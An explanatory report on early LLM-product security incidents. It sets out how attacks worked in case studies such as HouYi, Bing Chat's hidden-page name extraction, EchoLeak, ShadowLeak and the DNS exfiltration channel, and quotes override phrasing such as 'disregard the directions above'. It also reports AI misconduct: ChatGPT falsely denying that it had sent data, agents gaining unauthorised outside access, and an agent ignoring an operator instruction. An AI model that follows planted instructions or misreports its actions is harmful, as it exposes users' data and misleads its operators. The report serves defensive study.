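# Early security incidents in deployed LLM products, and why they drew little notice

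## Background: LLM products and their security incidents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It computes which words or pieces of words are likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats. An LLM product is a service built on such a model, including the software, data and accounts around it. Examples include ChatGPT, a coding assistant inside a programmer's editor, and a chatbot on a shop's website.

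Companies have offered LLM products since about 2020. In the first few years, some leaked users' data, some acted on instructions that strangers had planted, and some ran code they should not have run. Researchers and journalists wrote up many of these failures at the time. No failure from those years is known to have interrupted services or caused large losses across many organisations.

### The parts of an LLM product

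The model is only one part of an LLM product, and the company that runs the product (the operator) often rents the model from another company. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on how the product should behave. The software places this prompt before whatever the user types. To answer well, a product often needs retrieved content, which is material that neither the operator nor the user wrote, such as web pages, shared files or incoming mail. Many products also have tools, such as a search function or a program that sends email. Tools are ordinary software that runs when the model writes a request for it in an agreed format. A product that takes several steps and uses tools with little human direction is an agent.

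The rest of an LLM product resembles an ordinary website, with password-protected accounts, servers, and a database of stored conversations. These parts are easy to forget because the model gets most of the attention, but some of the early failures came from them and not from how a model handles language.

### One request through an email assistant

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that searches a user's email and calendar and acts in the user's name. The user might open a message and ask the assistant to reply with whatever the sender wants to know, using recent emails.

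The request first reaches the operator's servers, which check who the user is and open the right mailbox. Security can fail at this stage without involving the model. A thief with a stolen password can get in as the user, and a bug in the server software can show one customer another customer's conversations. If the user typed something confidential into the request, the operator now holds a copy.

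Next the software assembles the prompt, the full text that it sends to the model: the system prompt, then the earlier conversation, then the request. At this point, users can try to get around the operator's rules with input that makes the model ignore them (direct prompt injection). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that the user of an email assistant gains nothing by tricking it, because it has the same access as the user. A car dealer's customer, however, might try to trick its chatbot into offering a large discount.

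The model then requests a search, and the software adds the sender's message and several recent emails to the prompt. If the sender has hidden instructions in the message, the model processes them along with the rest of the prompt. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no password or access to the product, because anyone can send an email or a calendar invitation.

Finally, the model drafts a reply and the email tool sends it with the user's full authority. If no person or program checks the draft, anything an attacker has manipulated the model into writing is sent too. An attacker might want the model to send confidential plans to an outsider (exfiltration), ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action, or quietly delete an urgent email. Asking the user to confirm each message would stop much of this, but not all, because a draft can contain data encoded in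 invisible characters.

The product also stores the conversation, which can leak later through a database fault or, if the operator trains on conversations, through a future model's output.

### Why instructions and data arrive as one stream

Much of this is due to how a model processes text. The software joins the system prompt, the user's request and the retrieved emails into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. The operator's rules and the stranger's email enter that calculation in the same form. Products put markers between the parts, but the markers are also tokens. Developers also train models to give the operator's text priority, a learned tendency that the right wording can overcome.

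Prompt injection looks much like an older software problem called SQL injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and in an SQL injection attack a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a web form, which the database then runs as a command. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret the text as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that LLMs offer no place to apply such a fix. A model only predicts the next token and has no internal boundary between instructions and data. In his example, a recruiter's system scores job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, which the model treats as an instruction.

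He concludes that prompt injection may never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be, and that operators should limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds. His argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof, and it allows for defences that make attacks harder and rarer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of models, and they focus on restricting what agents may do after reading untrusted text.

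### From a flaw to a major disruption

The claim that an LLM product "had a security problem" can mean anything from a theoretical flaw to a crisis. The terms below distinguish these cases. All the examples concern one imaginary email assistant.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has | The assistant acts on instructions hidden in incoming mail. Nobody has tried it yet. |
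| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm and, by luck or early discovery, did not | A stranger's email makes the assistant draft a reply full of salary figures. The user notices and deletes the draft. |
| Security incident | An event that actually breaches confidentiality, integrity or availability in a live product | Another user gets the same email, presses send without reading, and the salaries reach the stranger. |
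| Major disruption | Interrupted services or large losses at many organisations at once, beyond the operator and the users it hit first | A new version of the email also makes each assistant forward it to every contact. Thousands of firms shut down their mail for days. |

Confidentiality means that information reaches only people with a right to it, integrity means that it stays accurate and complete, and availability means that authorized people can use the system when they need it. Two other common terms, proof of concept and CVE, are easy to misread as evidence of harm. A proof of concept is a demonstration by researchers that an attack works, without a real victim. A CVE is a public identifier for a catalogued software vulnerability, and a product can have several without anyone having suffered an attack. Evidence of real attacks comes from cases in the wild, where outsiders have used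 an attack.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than they look in the table. The near miss was arguably already an incident, since a stranger had corrupted the assistant's output before the user stepped in. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), a law on the cybersecurity of important organisations, uses nearly the same boundaries. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but did not, and an incident as one that did. Its top category is different, because a "large-scale cybersecurity incident" must cause more disruption than one member state can handle or have a significant impact on at least two. Five hundred firms in a single country could therefore suffer a major disruption without qualifying, as long as that country could handle it.

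*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI security incident more strictly, requiring that it both affect confidentiality, integrity or availability and lead to harm. The harms it lists are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A leak of customers' conversations would probably qualify, because it would break privacy law in many places. A leaked system prompt also breaches confidentiality, but whether it qualifies may depend on whether one regards the prompt as intellectual property.

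Their taxonomy is a reporting form with two linked parts. The vulnerability record describes the system, including the model version, its intended use, the origin of its data, weights and code, and the system prompt if there is one. It also records whether the attack targeted the model alone. The incident record covers who had access, which defences were in place, whether anyone acted on purpose, and what damage followed. Each record can link to several of the other kind.

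The group began by asking twelve specialists what such a form should contain. In a later trial, three of the authors tagged the same five incidents, and their tags overlapped fairly well, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.71 (1 means identical sets). They disagreed most about harm, where two of the three had much less background. The trial was small, and the disagreement about harm is a slight concern because harm determines whether something is an incident at all. ETSI, a European standards body, still chose the taxonomy in late 2025 as the basis for a reporting standard.

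The definition of an incident affects what gets counted. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also depends on harm. The duty doesn't cover a compromised agent that harms nobody.

### Security and safety

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) roughly defines security as protecting a system from attackers and safety as protecting people from the system, following older practice in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. For example, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a safety failure, while someone extracting confidential records from a model's training data is a security failure.

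*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead separates safety from security by intent, treating unintended harm as a safety issue and deliberate harm as a security issue. The two approaches usually agree, but they differ on accidents such as a server bug that shows users each other's conversations. Judged by intent, this is a safety issue because nobody attacked the system, but it is a security incident under the table's definition because it breaches confidentiality.

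Intent also changes how one should estimate risk. Engineers can estimate the frequency of accidents from past data, but attackers look for the weakest point and adapt. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that would happen by chance once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. A long record of smooth operation is therefore weaker evidence of security than of safety.

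Jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to drop its built-in refusals, show how the two concerns differ. Critics say the resulting bomb-making advice is too naive to be dangerous. The security reply is that the refusals are a protective property of the system, and a jailbreak breaks that property even if the advice is useless. Both points can be true. Qi and colleagues add that the second will matter more as models become more capable, because the same jailbreak would then produce more harmful output.

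A security breach can also cause the harm that safety work tries to prevent, as when an attacker takes over an assistant and turns it against its owner. In 2026, security and safety failures became harder to tell apart. Pustozerova and colleagues cite incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These were security failures for the organisations whose systems were accessed, but for the developers of the agents they were at least as much safety failures.

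### Deployment from 2020

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened its API, which let other companies' software call its models (OpenAI, 2020). It described the interface as "text in, text out", and customers could build almost anything on it. One of the first products to run on the new model, GPT-3, was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. That August, the game's maker wrote on Twitter that the first reply to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API (nickwalton00, 2020).

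GitHub Copilot followed in 2021 and brought model-written code into programmers' editors. ChatGPT arrived in November 2022 and made the technology familiar to the general public. A typical product worked mainly on what its user gave it until early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat could, with the user's permission, read the web pages open in the browser. By 1 March, Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who follows LLM security closely, had shared a demonstration in which text planted in a web page made Bing Chat try to con the visitor out of personal information.

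Three weeks later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced tools that let ChatGPT fetch current information, run computations and use other companies' services. The first plugins included travel sites, a grocery service and Zapier. The Decoder reported that Zapier connected ChatGPT to Gmail, Google Sheets and other applications, so a manipulated model could now reach a user's mailbox. Iqbal warned in *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAIs ChatGPT Plugins* that the plugins were written by outside developers and should not be trusted by default. Agents have since extended this access. They pursue a goal over many steps, keep memory between steps and choose tools as they go, so the cause of an incident may come many steps before its effect.

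### Known failures, little damage

About two months after the plugins appeared, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had a working attack. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes the proof of concept, in which ChatGPT opened a web page with planted instructions, fetched the user's latest email through Zapier, and sent its contents out through another web request. By the middle of 2023 it was public knowledge that a stranger's web page could steal private email through ChatGPT, which had a huge audience, but no major disruption followed.

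The number of incidents has grown since then, but in September 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues still found an extensive academic literature on attacks and "relatively few documented operational incidents". The record may be thin because little went wrong, or because operators repaired their products without disclosing the incidents. A low number of early incidents also does not rule out many later ones. Security specialists knew of SQL injection in the 1990s, yet by David C's account the attacks peaked only around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. He fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection if developers build LLMs into most applications without designing for the risk.

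## Users who override a product's instructions

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, and the attack is the text they type into the product. The usual example is a simple translation app. The operator writes a one-line instruction to translate English into French. The software adds the user's sentence after that line, and the model receives both as a single text. If the user types a greeting, the model outputs it in French.

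Suppose the user instead types an English sentence telling the model to disregard the directions above and output a taunt. The operator's instruction requires the model to translate that whole sentence, including the taunt, while the user's requires it to output the taunt without translating anything. Both instructions reach the model in the same form, so the outcome depends on the model's training and the wording. GPT-3 output the taunt, and a translation app built on it would have shown this to the user as the translation.

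### Who found it first

Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted this example on Twitter on 11 September 2022. He then added a warning to the operator's line that the text might contain tricks, but the model returned the taunt again. A day later, Willison (2022) gave the attack its lasting name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He also showed that it could expose the operator's instructions. When his input asked for a copy of the full prompt, GPT-3 printed it, partly in Spanish.

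Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) documents a private written report of the flaw that the company sent to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, four months before the public demonstration. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble kept the matter confidential until 22 September. On 13 May, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether something like SQL injection would work on services built around GPT-3, and called it "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that user with coining the term.

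Within days of naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable defense against this attack. By then, members of the public were already using it on a live product.

### The public cases

remoteli.io was a Twitter bot that promoted remote jobs and used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. On 15 September 2022, users discovered that the bot would publicly follow new instructions they put in their tweets. The Decoder reported that it took responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and called members of the US Congress serial killers. When asked for a credible threat against the president, it replied that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". It also revealed its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote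 work and to write as "we". Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot* gave the lack of any need for programming as one reason Willison's amusement was turning to concern. Some of the posts broke Twitter's rules and could have got the account banned, but the revealed instructions had little value.

In February 2023, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told Microsoft's Bing Chat to disregard its earlier instructions and asked what was written at the beginning of the document above. The reply contained Microsoft's internal guidelines for the chatbot and its codename, Sydney. Another student got the same material by posing as an OpenAI developer. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said its controls were still evolving. A leaked system prompt may not be sensitive in itself, but IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* notes that an attacker can use it as a template for malicious input,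 because a model is more likely to follow input that resembles its real instructions.

In December 2023, a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to "agree" to sell him a car for one dollar. The dealer never sold the car at that price. A month later, customers of the delivery company DPD discovered that its customer-service chatbot would swear on request, and DPD switched it off. The Economist called the DPD abuse "annoying rather than costly" (excerpted in Willison, 2025).

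In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger, and ordered the airline to compensate him. He had asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and bought tickets after the chatbot told him he could claim the reduction after his trip. The case did not involve prompt injection, because he had asked an honest question and had not overridden the chatbot's instructions.

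The ruling still matters for the other cases because it shows that a chatbot's answer alone can cost its operator money. It probably would not have helped the man with the one-dollar car, because he had steered the chatbot into the answer he wanted, whereas the airline's passenger had no reason to doubt the answer he relied on.

### Two measurements from 2023

These cases became known because they were funny, and they are little evidence of how many products had the same flaw. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested commercial products for it. They first tried the attacks then in circulation on ten products, and partly succeeded on two. Many products treated the user's text as material to analyse, not as a question to answer. One that weighed up decisions listed the pros and cons of the attack. Others accepted only fixed formats,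 or worked in several timed steps, so that a manipulated answer took too long to appear.

The group then built a tool called HouYi to get around these obstacles. HouYi sends sample questions to a product and uses an LLM to infer the product's purpose from the answers. It then writes an input in three parts. The first is a normal request that suits the product, the second makes the preceding text seem finished, for example by switching to another language, and the third is the attacker's real request. If the product's reply shows that the attack failed, HouYi changes the first two parts and tries again.

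HouYi succeeded against 31 of 36 products, and it got 13 of them to output their system prompts. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, which had over 20 million users. Three of the five products that resisted it ran on specialised models. The count of 31 is somewhat generous because it includes general chatbots that wrote a sorting program or a promotional email on request, which is close to their intended use.

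Liu and colleagues also estimated the cost of free use of a product's model. For Parea, a free service that improved users' prompts, the estimate was $259.20 a day, assuming 90,000 tokens a minute around the clock at $0.002 per thousand tokens. They warn of losses in the millions of dollars across the 31 affected products. At Parea's rate, nonstop use of all 31 for a year would cost about $2.9 million in total, and an operator would presumably notice the bill well before then. Some operators now forbid off-topic work in the system prompt. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), which measured injection risks in third-party chatbot plugins across more than 10,000 websites, included a system prompt of this kind that explicitly banned programming help in its experiments.

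The second study, *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023), tested versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build by writing instructions and uploading files. It covered 216 custom GPTs, 16 made by OpenAI and 200 by outside builders, in the month that OpenAI introduced them. With up to three attempts per attack, the researchers extracted the system prompt from 210 (97.2%) and the uploaded files from all 24 where they attempted it. Some of the extracted prompts contained an instruction not to share them.

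The files are the more serious finding, since a builder might upload a price list or unpublished course material and assume that only the model would read it. The group also had four of its own members attack a popular defensive prompt, with ten tries each. According to the paper's summary, they succeeded every time. In its table of results, however, three of the four never extracted the system prompt from the version that could not run code, so removing that tool protected the prompt more than telling the model to keep it secret.

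### What has changed since

Apparently, little had changed on OpenAI's platform by 2025. In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei and Xue (2025) repeated the exercise on 10,000 custom GPTs. They first asked for the instructions outright. If that failed, they disguised the request as a spelling check or a translation, and then tried to reconstruct the instructions over a longer conversation. Single prompts extracted the instructions from 98.8% of the GPTs, and conversations extracted them from about half of the rest. The samples and attacks differ from those of 2023, so the small rise from 97.2% is not meaningful, but there is no sign of improvement. Of the custom GPTs whose instructions included some defence, 77.5% still revealed their instructions under the basic attacks. Longer defences worked better, especially those that included examples of attacks and how to refuse them.

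Results for the large commercial models are harder to interpret. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses among 28 strategies for extracting a system prompt and learns which ones work on each target. They ran it on 41 models in January 2026 and reported success on all of them, but they counted an extraction as successful if separate attempts produced similar text, whether or not it matched the real prompt. Only 2% of the results were verbatim. Another 68% contained just a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless, which a model could plausibly have produced from its training without a system prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer.

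Still, the method recovers real prompts in some cases. xAI publishes the system prompt of its Grok model, and the text the agent extracted from Grok scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical. The score was 0.87 for Gemini CLI, a coding assistant whose prompt is in its public source code. Zheng and colleagues also tested defences by planting known prompts in four leading models. An added instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the similarity of the extracted text by 6% on average, but slightly raised it for one model. Adding a full catalogue of attack methods and how to respond to them lowered the similarity by 18%.

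I read these figures to mean that most products still leak the gist of their system prompts, while exact copies have become rarer outside the custom GPT store. Length may be part of the reason, since *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that extraction works less well on longer and more structured prompts, which are typical of agents. Its test material came from public collections of leaked system prompts. Enough prompts have now leaked for *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) to study them as a genre of document, including their contradictory rules and outdated references.

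### What the attacker could reach

The flaw was nearly universal in 2023 and is still common, but the losses were small, mainly because injection changes what the model writes without changing the permissions of the surrounding software. The remoteli.io bot could already post tweets, so attackers could change what it posted. Bing Chat's system prompt was already part of Liu's own session, and reading it gave him no access to anyone else's. The car dealer's visitor and DPD's customers got replies on their own screens, and the companies were harmed when these users showed the replies to others.

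By the same reasoning, losses should be larger where the product can do more for its user, and refunds are a good test of this. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support task in which the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue one. An agent that fails this task can only make a false promise. After the Air Canada ruling, that promise might cost the company money, but making it doesn't transfer any.

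If the limit on a refund tool exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, a user can try to talk the model out of it. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tests this with a message disguised as a system notice cancelling the old policy. If the payment software enforces the limit, the same message can get the attacker at most a refund within that limit.

A transcript in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) shows why an instruction alone is a weak safeguard. The operator had told a support agent to go through a retention script before honouring a refund, but the agent mistook this instruction for a prompt injection and skipped the script. It still kept to its $500 limit and passed the customer's $899 claim to the billing department. An operator can't count on a model to choose the right instruction to ignore. Even an enforced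 limit on each refund needs a second limit on the total, since a hundred fraudulent refunds of $500 come to $50,000.

Overriding a product's instructions can do even more harm when the product has database access, because it can expose other customers' data. Willison was already using GPT-3 in 2022 to turn plain-language questions into SQL queries. Suppose a shop's chatbot does the same, and its software runs whatever query the model writes, as the maths app MathGPT did with program code. If the software's database account can read every order, a user who redirects the model can read other customers' orders, and if the account can also write, the user can change them. If the software itself restricts each query to the logged-in customer's records, the same attack returns only the attacker's own orders.

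Even with that restriction, an agent can leak information, because a company's records on a customer may include notes that the customer should not see. In a test reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent noted that it should not reveal the internal flags on a customer's profile, then told the customer that the profile showed concerns about past refund behaviour.

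## Hidden instructions in the content a product reads

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in content the product reads, and another user's ordinary request brings that text into the prompt. The victim is that user. This differs from the car dealer case, in which a man tricked a chatbot into agreeing to a one-dollar sale for his own benefit.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named this attack and listed ways to deliver it. An attacker can put instructions on a public page and push that page up the search results, or email them to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail. An attacker can also get users to paste the instructions, for example by altering what they copy from a website. The inserted text can be short, because it can direct the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere. Users often can't see it, since a page's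 code can contain text that the browser never displays.

### The first demonstrations

Greshake and colleagues first used their own test application, which gave GPT-4 and an older model tools for searching the web, opening pages, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. All the tools returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real mailbox or website. The group then tested Bing Chat, which could read open web pages, by hiding instructions in the code of pages on their own computers, where no other Bing user would come across them.

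One set of instructions told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about his plans and his work. When he said he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered him a link to an "exclusive" community. The link's address ended with the letters of the name, scrambled. If he had followed it, the name could have reached whoever ran the site. The planted text specified the goal but none of these steps.

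At the time, Bing Chat ended a session if the user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page, evidently because the filter checked only what users typed.

The test application showed what might happen once products had more tools. An instruction in an incoming email made the model look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them, so it could infect their assistants too. Another made the model save part of the attack in its notes. When the researchers reset the model and asked it to consult those notes, the attack resumed. In a third test, the model fetched new commands from a mock attacker's server before answering each request.

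GitHub Copilot was a harder target. Instructions in a code comment could affect its suggestions, but they worked much less well in larger programs, where Copilot's software selects which pieces of code to put in the prompt. All these demonstrations were qualitative. They showed that the attacks were possible, and the researchers themselves acted as the victims.

### Three conditions for stealing data

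Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the data-theft version of this attack to three conditions: the product has access to private data, processes untrusted content, and can communicate externally. If all three hold, an attacker can plant instructions that make the product collect the data and send it out.

In a hypothetical case, a letting agency's staff use an assistant connected to the office mailbox. A stranger emails the agency about a flat and adds instructions below the message in white text, telling the assistant to find a tenant's bank details and display a picture whose web address contains them. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant processes the stranger's email, searches the mailbox, and ends its summary with the picture. To display it, the employee's browser requests the picture from the stranger's server, which receives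 the bank details as part of the request.

The agency could stop this theft in three ways:

- **No private data.** It connects the assistant only to a separate mailbox for public enquiries. The model still obeys the hidden message and the picture still loads, but the search finds no bank details to put in the address.
- **No untrusted content.** It lets the assistant search the whole mailbox but has the software pass on only messages that colleagues wrote. The stranger's text never enters the prompt, unless a colleague forwards it.
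- **No channel out.** The assistant keeps the whole mailbox, strangers' emails included, but the chat window displays only plain text, and the assistant cannot send mail or open web pages. The employee sees a strange web address with a tenant's bank details in it. The stranger gets nothing.

Even with the channel closed, the injection has succeeded, because the model did what the stranger wanted. The hidden message could also have made the model leave an urgent complaint out of the summary. The trifecta is a test for data theft and does not cover every harm that planted instructions can do.

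Each remedy also makes the product less useful. An assistant without access to the agency's mail can't answer questions about it, and one that ignores email from strangers is little use to a business that gets its customers by email. Limiting output to plain text removes less, which probably helps explain why vendors have mostly responded by blocking the route by which data leaves.

A filter that recognises planted instructions would avoid these drawbacks, but Willison distrusts such products. Their makers typically claim to catch about 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep rewording an attack until one version gets through.

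Vendors also can't close a channel that users open themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting tools to models, lets people combine tools from different makers, each of which might be safe alone. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, and could also open private code and publish proposed changes.

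### Images and links as the channel out

Most chat products format their answers with Markdown, a notation that uses plain text to represent headings, links and images. When an answer contains an image, the user's browser contacts the server in the image's address, usually without waiting for a click. An image can therefore be used to carry stolen data, because almost any text can be added to its address and the server's owner can read the whole address in the server's log.

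A link does the same thing if the user clicks it. In Greshake's tests, Bing Chat could hide a suspicious address behind innocent wording, because Markdown lets the visible text of a link differ from its destination. With plugins, ChatGPT could open web addresses itself, and Rehberger's Zapier attack used this more direct route.

In November 2023, security researchers used instructions planted in a Google Docs file to make Google Bard leak data through an image. Vissers, in *Real-world attacks on LLM applications*, presents this as a real-world incident in which "attackers" tricked Bard. The product was real, but there was no known victim. Writing about prompt injection often fails to distinguish researchers' demonstrations from attacks that harm users, which makes the record look worse than it is.

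Willison lists 14 products in which he saw this pattern between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat, Grok and Claude's iPhone app. Vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel. But fixing one product didn't protect the next, even within the same company. Google had the problem in Bard in November 2023, NotebookLM in April 2024 and AI Studio in August 2024.

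*Trust No AI* (2024) describes how two other vendors dealt with links. Amazon stopped its business assistant, Amazon Q, from displaying clickable links. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works across a company's mail and documents, a phishing email could make the assistant search the user's inbox and encode what it found in a link, using characters that don't show on screen. The link looked ordinary, and the user only had to click it for the attack to work. A researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

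These fixes are worthwhile because they don't depend on the model. Software that blocks outside images will do so whatever the model has written. But the model is still just as likely to follow planted instructions, so the attack can work again through the next channel that developers overlook. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes on Google's behalf that a company can't solve the problem once and move on.

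### EchoLeak and later cases

In June 2025, less than a year after that fix, Aim Security published another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack, EchoLeak, also began with an email, but the victim didn't have to click on anything. Copilot could retrieve both the email and internal documents from the victim's company, so one request could bring the attacker's text and confidential data into the same prompt.

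Microsoft had defences against this, and *EchoLeak* (2025) explains how the attack got past them. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed the ones in the email. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from answers, but not those in a less common Markdown style that puts the address separately from the link's text. The browser would load content only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams preview service on one of those domains passed the researchers' request on to their server.

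EchoLeak received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores measure what an attacker could do. Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known exploitation against customers. By this report's definitions, EchoLeak was a serious vulnerability with a proof of concept. It is often called the first real-world attack of its kind, which is fair if "real-world" means that the target was a product in commercial use.

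ShadowLeak, from the same summer, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. An email with invisible instructions made the agent look for sensitive messages and open a web address containing what it had found. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the victim's browser, so the employer's own monitoring might have shown no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the case is not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

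In January 2026, The Hacker News reported a flaw in Google's Gemini that Miggo Security had demonstrated by sending a calendar invitation with instructions in its description, without using an image or a link. The instructions took effect only when the user asked Gemini a question such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless answer. In many companies' calendar settings, the sender of the invitation could see the new event and read the summary. Google fixed the flaw. The Hacker News did not report whether attackers had used it.

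The calendar case shows how hard it is to list every channel through which data can leave a product. Any place the product can write to and the attacker can read from will work, including less obvious ones such as calendar events. The same article describes researchers at the security company Praetorian extracting a system prompt through the fields of a form.

Two months later, Check Point described a hidden way to send data out of ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs code in an isolated environment that was not supposed to send data to the internet. As Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* explains, the environment could still make DNS requests, which computers use to look up the numerical address behind a website's name. Such a request reaches a server run by the name's owner, so someone can send data to that server by putting it in the name. In Check Point's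 demonstration, the user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results, and the patient's details went to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent anything to a third party, it said no.

The user had to enter the malicious prompt in this case. Check Point suggested that an attacker could post it online as a productivity tip. Greshake and colleagues described this type of attack, in which users deliver the injection themselves. OpenAI deployed a fix on 20 February 2026, over a month before Check Point published. Whether anyone exploited the flaw before then is unknown.

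Researchers kept finding such gaps through the summer. Anthropic had restricted Claude's tool for opening web pages to addresses that came from the user or from a search, so that planted instructions couldn't make Claude put private data into a new address. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and in July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used this to get around the restriction. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and falsely stated on it that Claude had to spell out its user's name to log in. Claude followed one link after another and gave away the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

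The same month, Håkon Måløy showed that an attack like Greshake's self-forwarding email also worked in Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter the document it was drafting and copy the instructions into it. Anyone who later used that draft as a source could pass them on. Because the attack does its damage by altering documents, it doesn't need a way to send data out. Microsoft had 144 days' notice before publication, but no mitigation covered the whole class of attack.

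None of these cases involved a confirmed theft from a customer, but the evidence that no theft occurred varies in strength. Microsoft reported "no known exploitation." It ran the service and could search its own records, but it also had an interest in finding none. There is no comparable public assurance for Gemini's calendar flaw or ChatGPT's DNS channel.

### What outsiders have planted

Researchers have demonstrated what planted instructions can do. Several groups have also searched the web and their own security data for instructions planted by other people, and they have found many, mostly with modest aims.

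Job applicants were among the first to use hidden prompts. Vissers reports that Kaspersky, an antivirus company, searched the open internet in 2024 and collected hundreds of them. One was an instruction to ChatGPT to describe the writer as among the world's best Python developers, presumably meant for recruiters who had software read CVs for them. The search could find CVs on public websites, but not those uploaded to employers' recruitment systems, where such prompts would be most useful. Some academic papers have also contained hidden prompts meant to get favourable reviews. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists these and the "hire me" prompts as low-impact or anecdotal cases.

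The largest count of planted prompts comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches were harmless, such as tutorials on the subject, so they checked the matches with sorting rules and manual review. They confirmed 12,075 planted prompts on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight pages in a million. They found more using two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387.

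Only 13 of these prompts were written to steal data, and nine of those targeted just the system prompt. Another 48 promoted job candidates. About 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation, for example by having a model write a positive review or treat a page as the authoritative source on its subject. The largest group by far, 8,469 prompts, told the model to output junk such as random numbers.

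Site operators themselves had planted about 80% of the prompts in the Common Crawl part of the data. Many seem to have wanted to keep AI companies' crawlers away. Over 4,000 prompts in the full set forbade the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were traps to detect bots. Some hiring sites use such traps to catch applicants who fill in forms with agents, so employers as well as applicants now hide prompts. Khodayari and colleagues class the junk prompts as attacks, but a site owner who feeds nonsense to an unwanted crawler may see it as self-defence.

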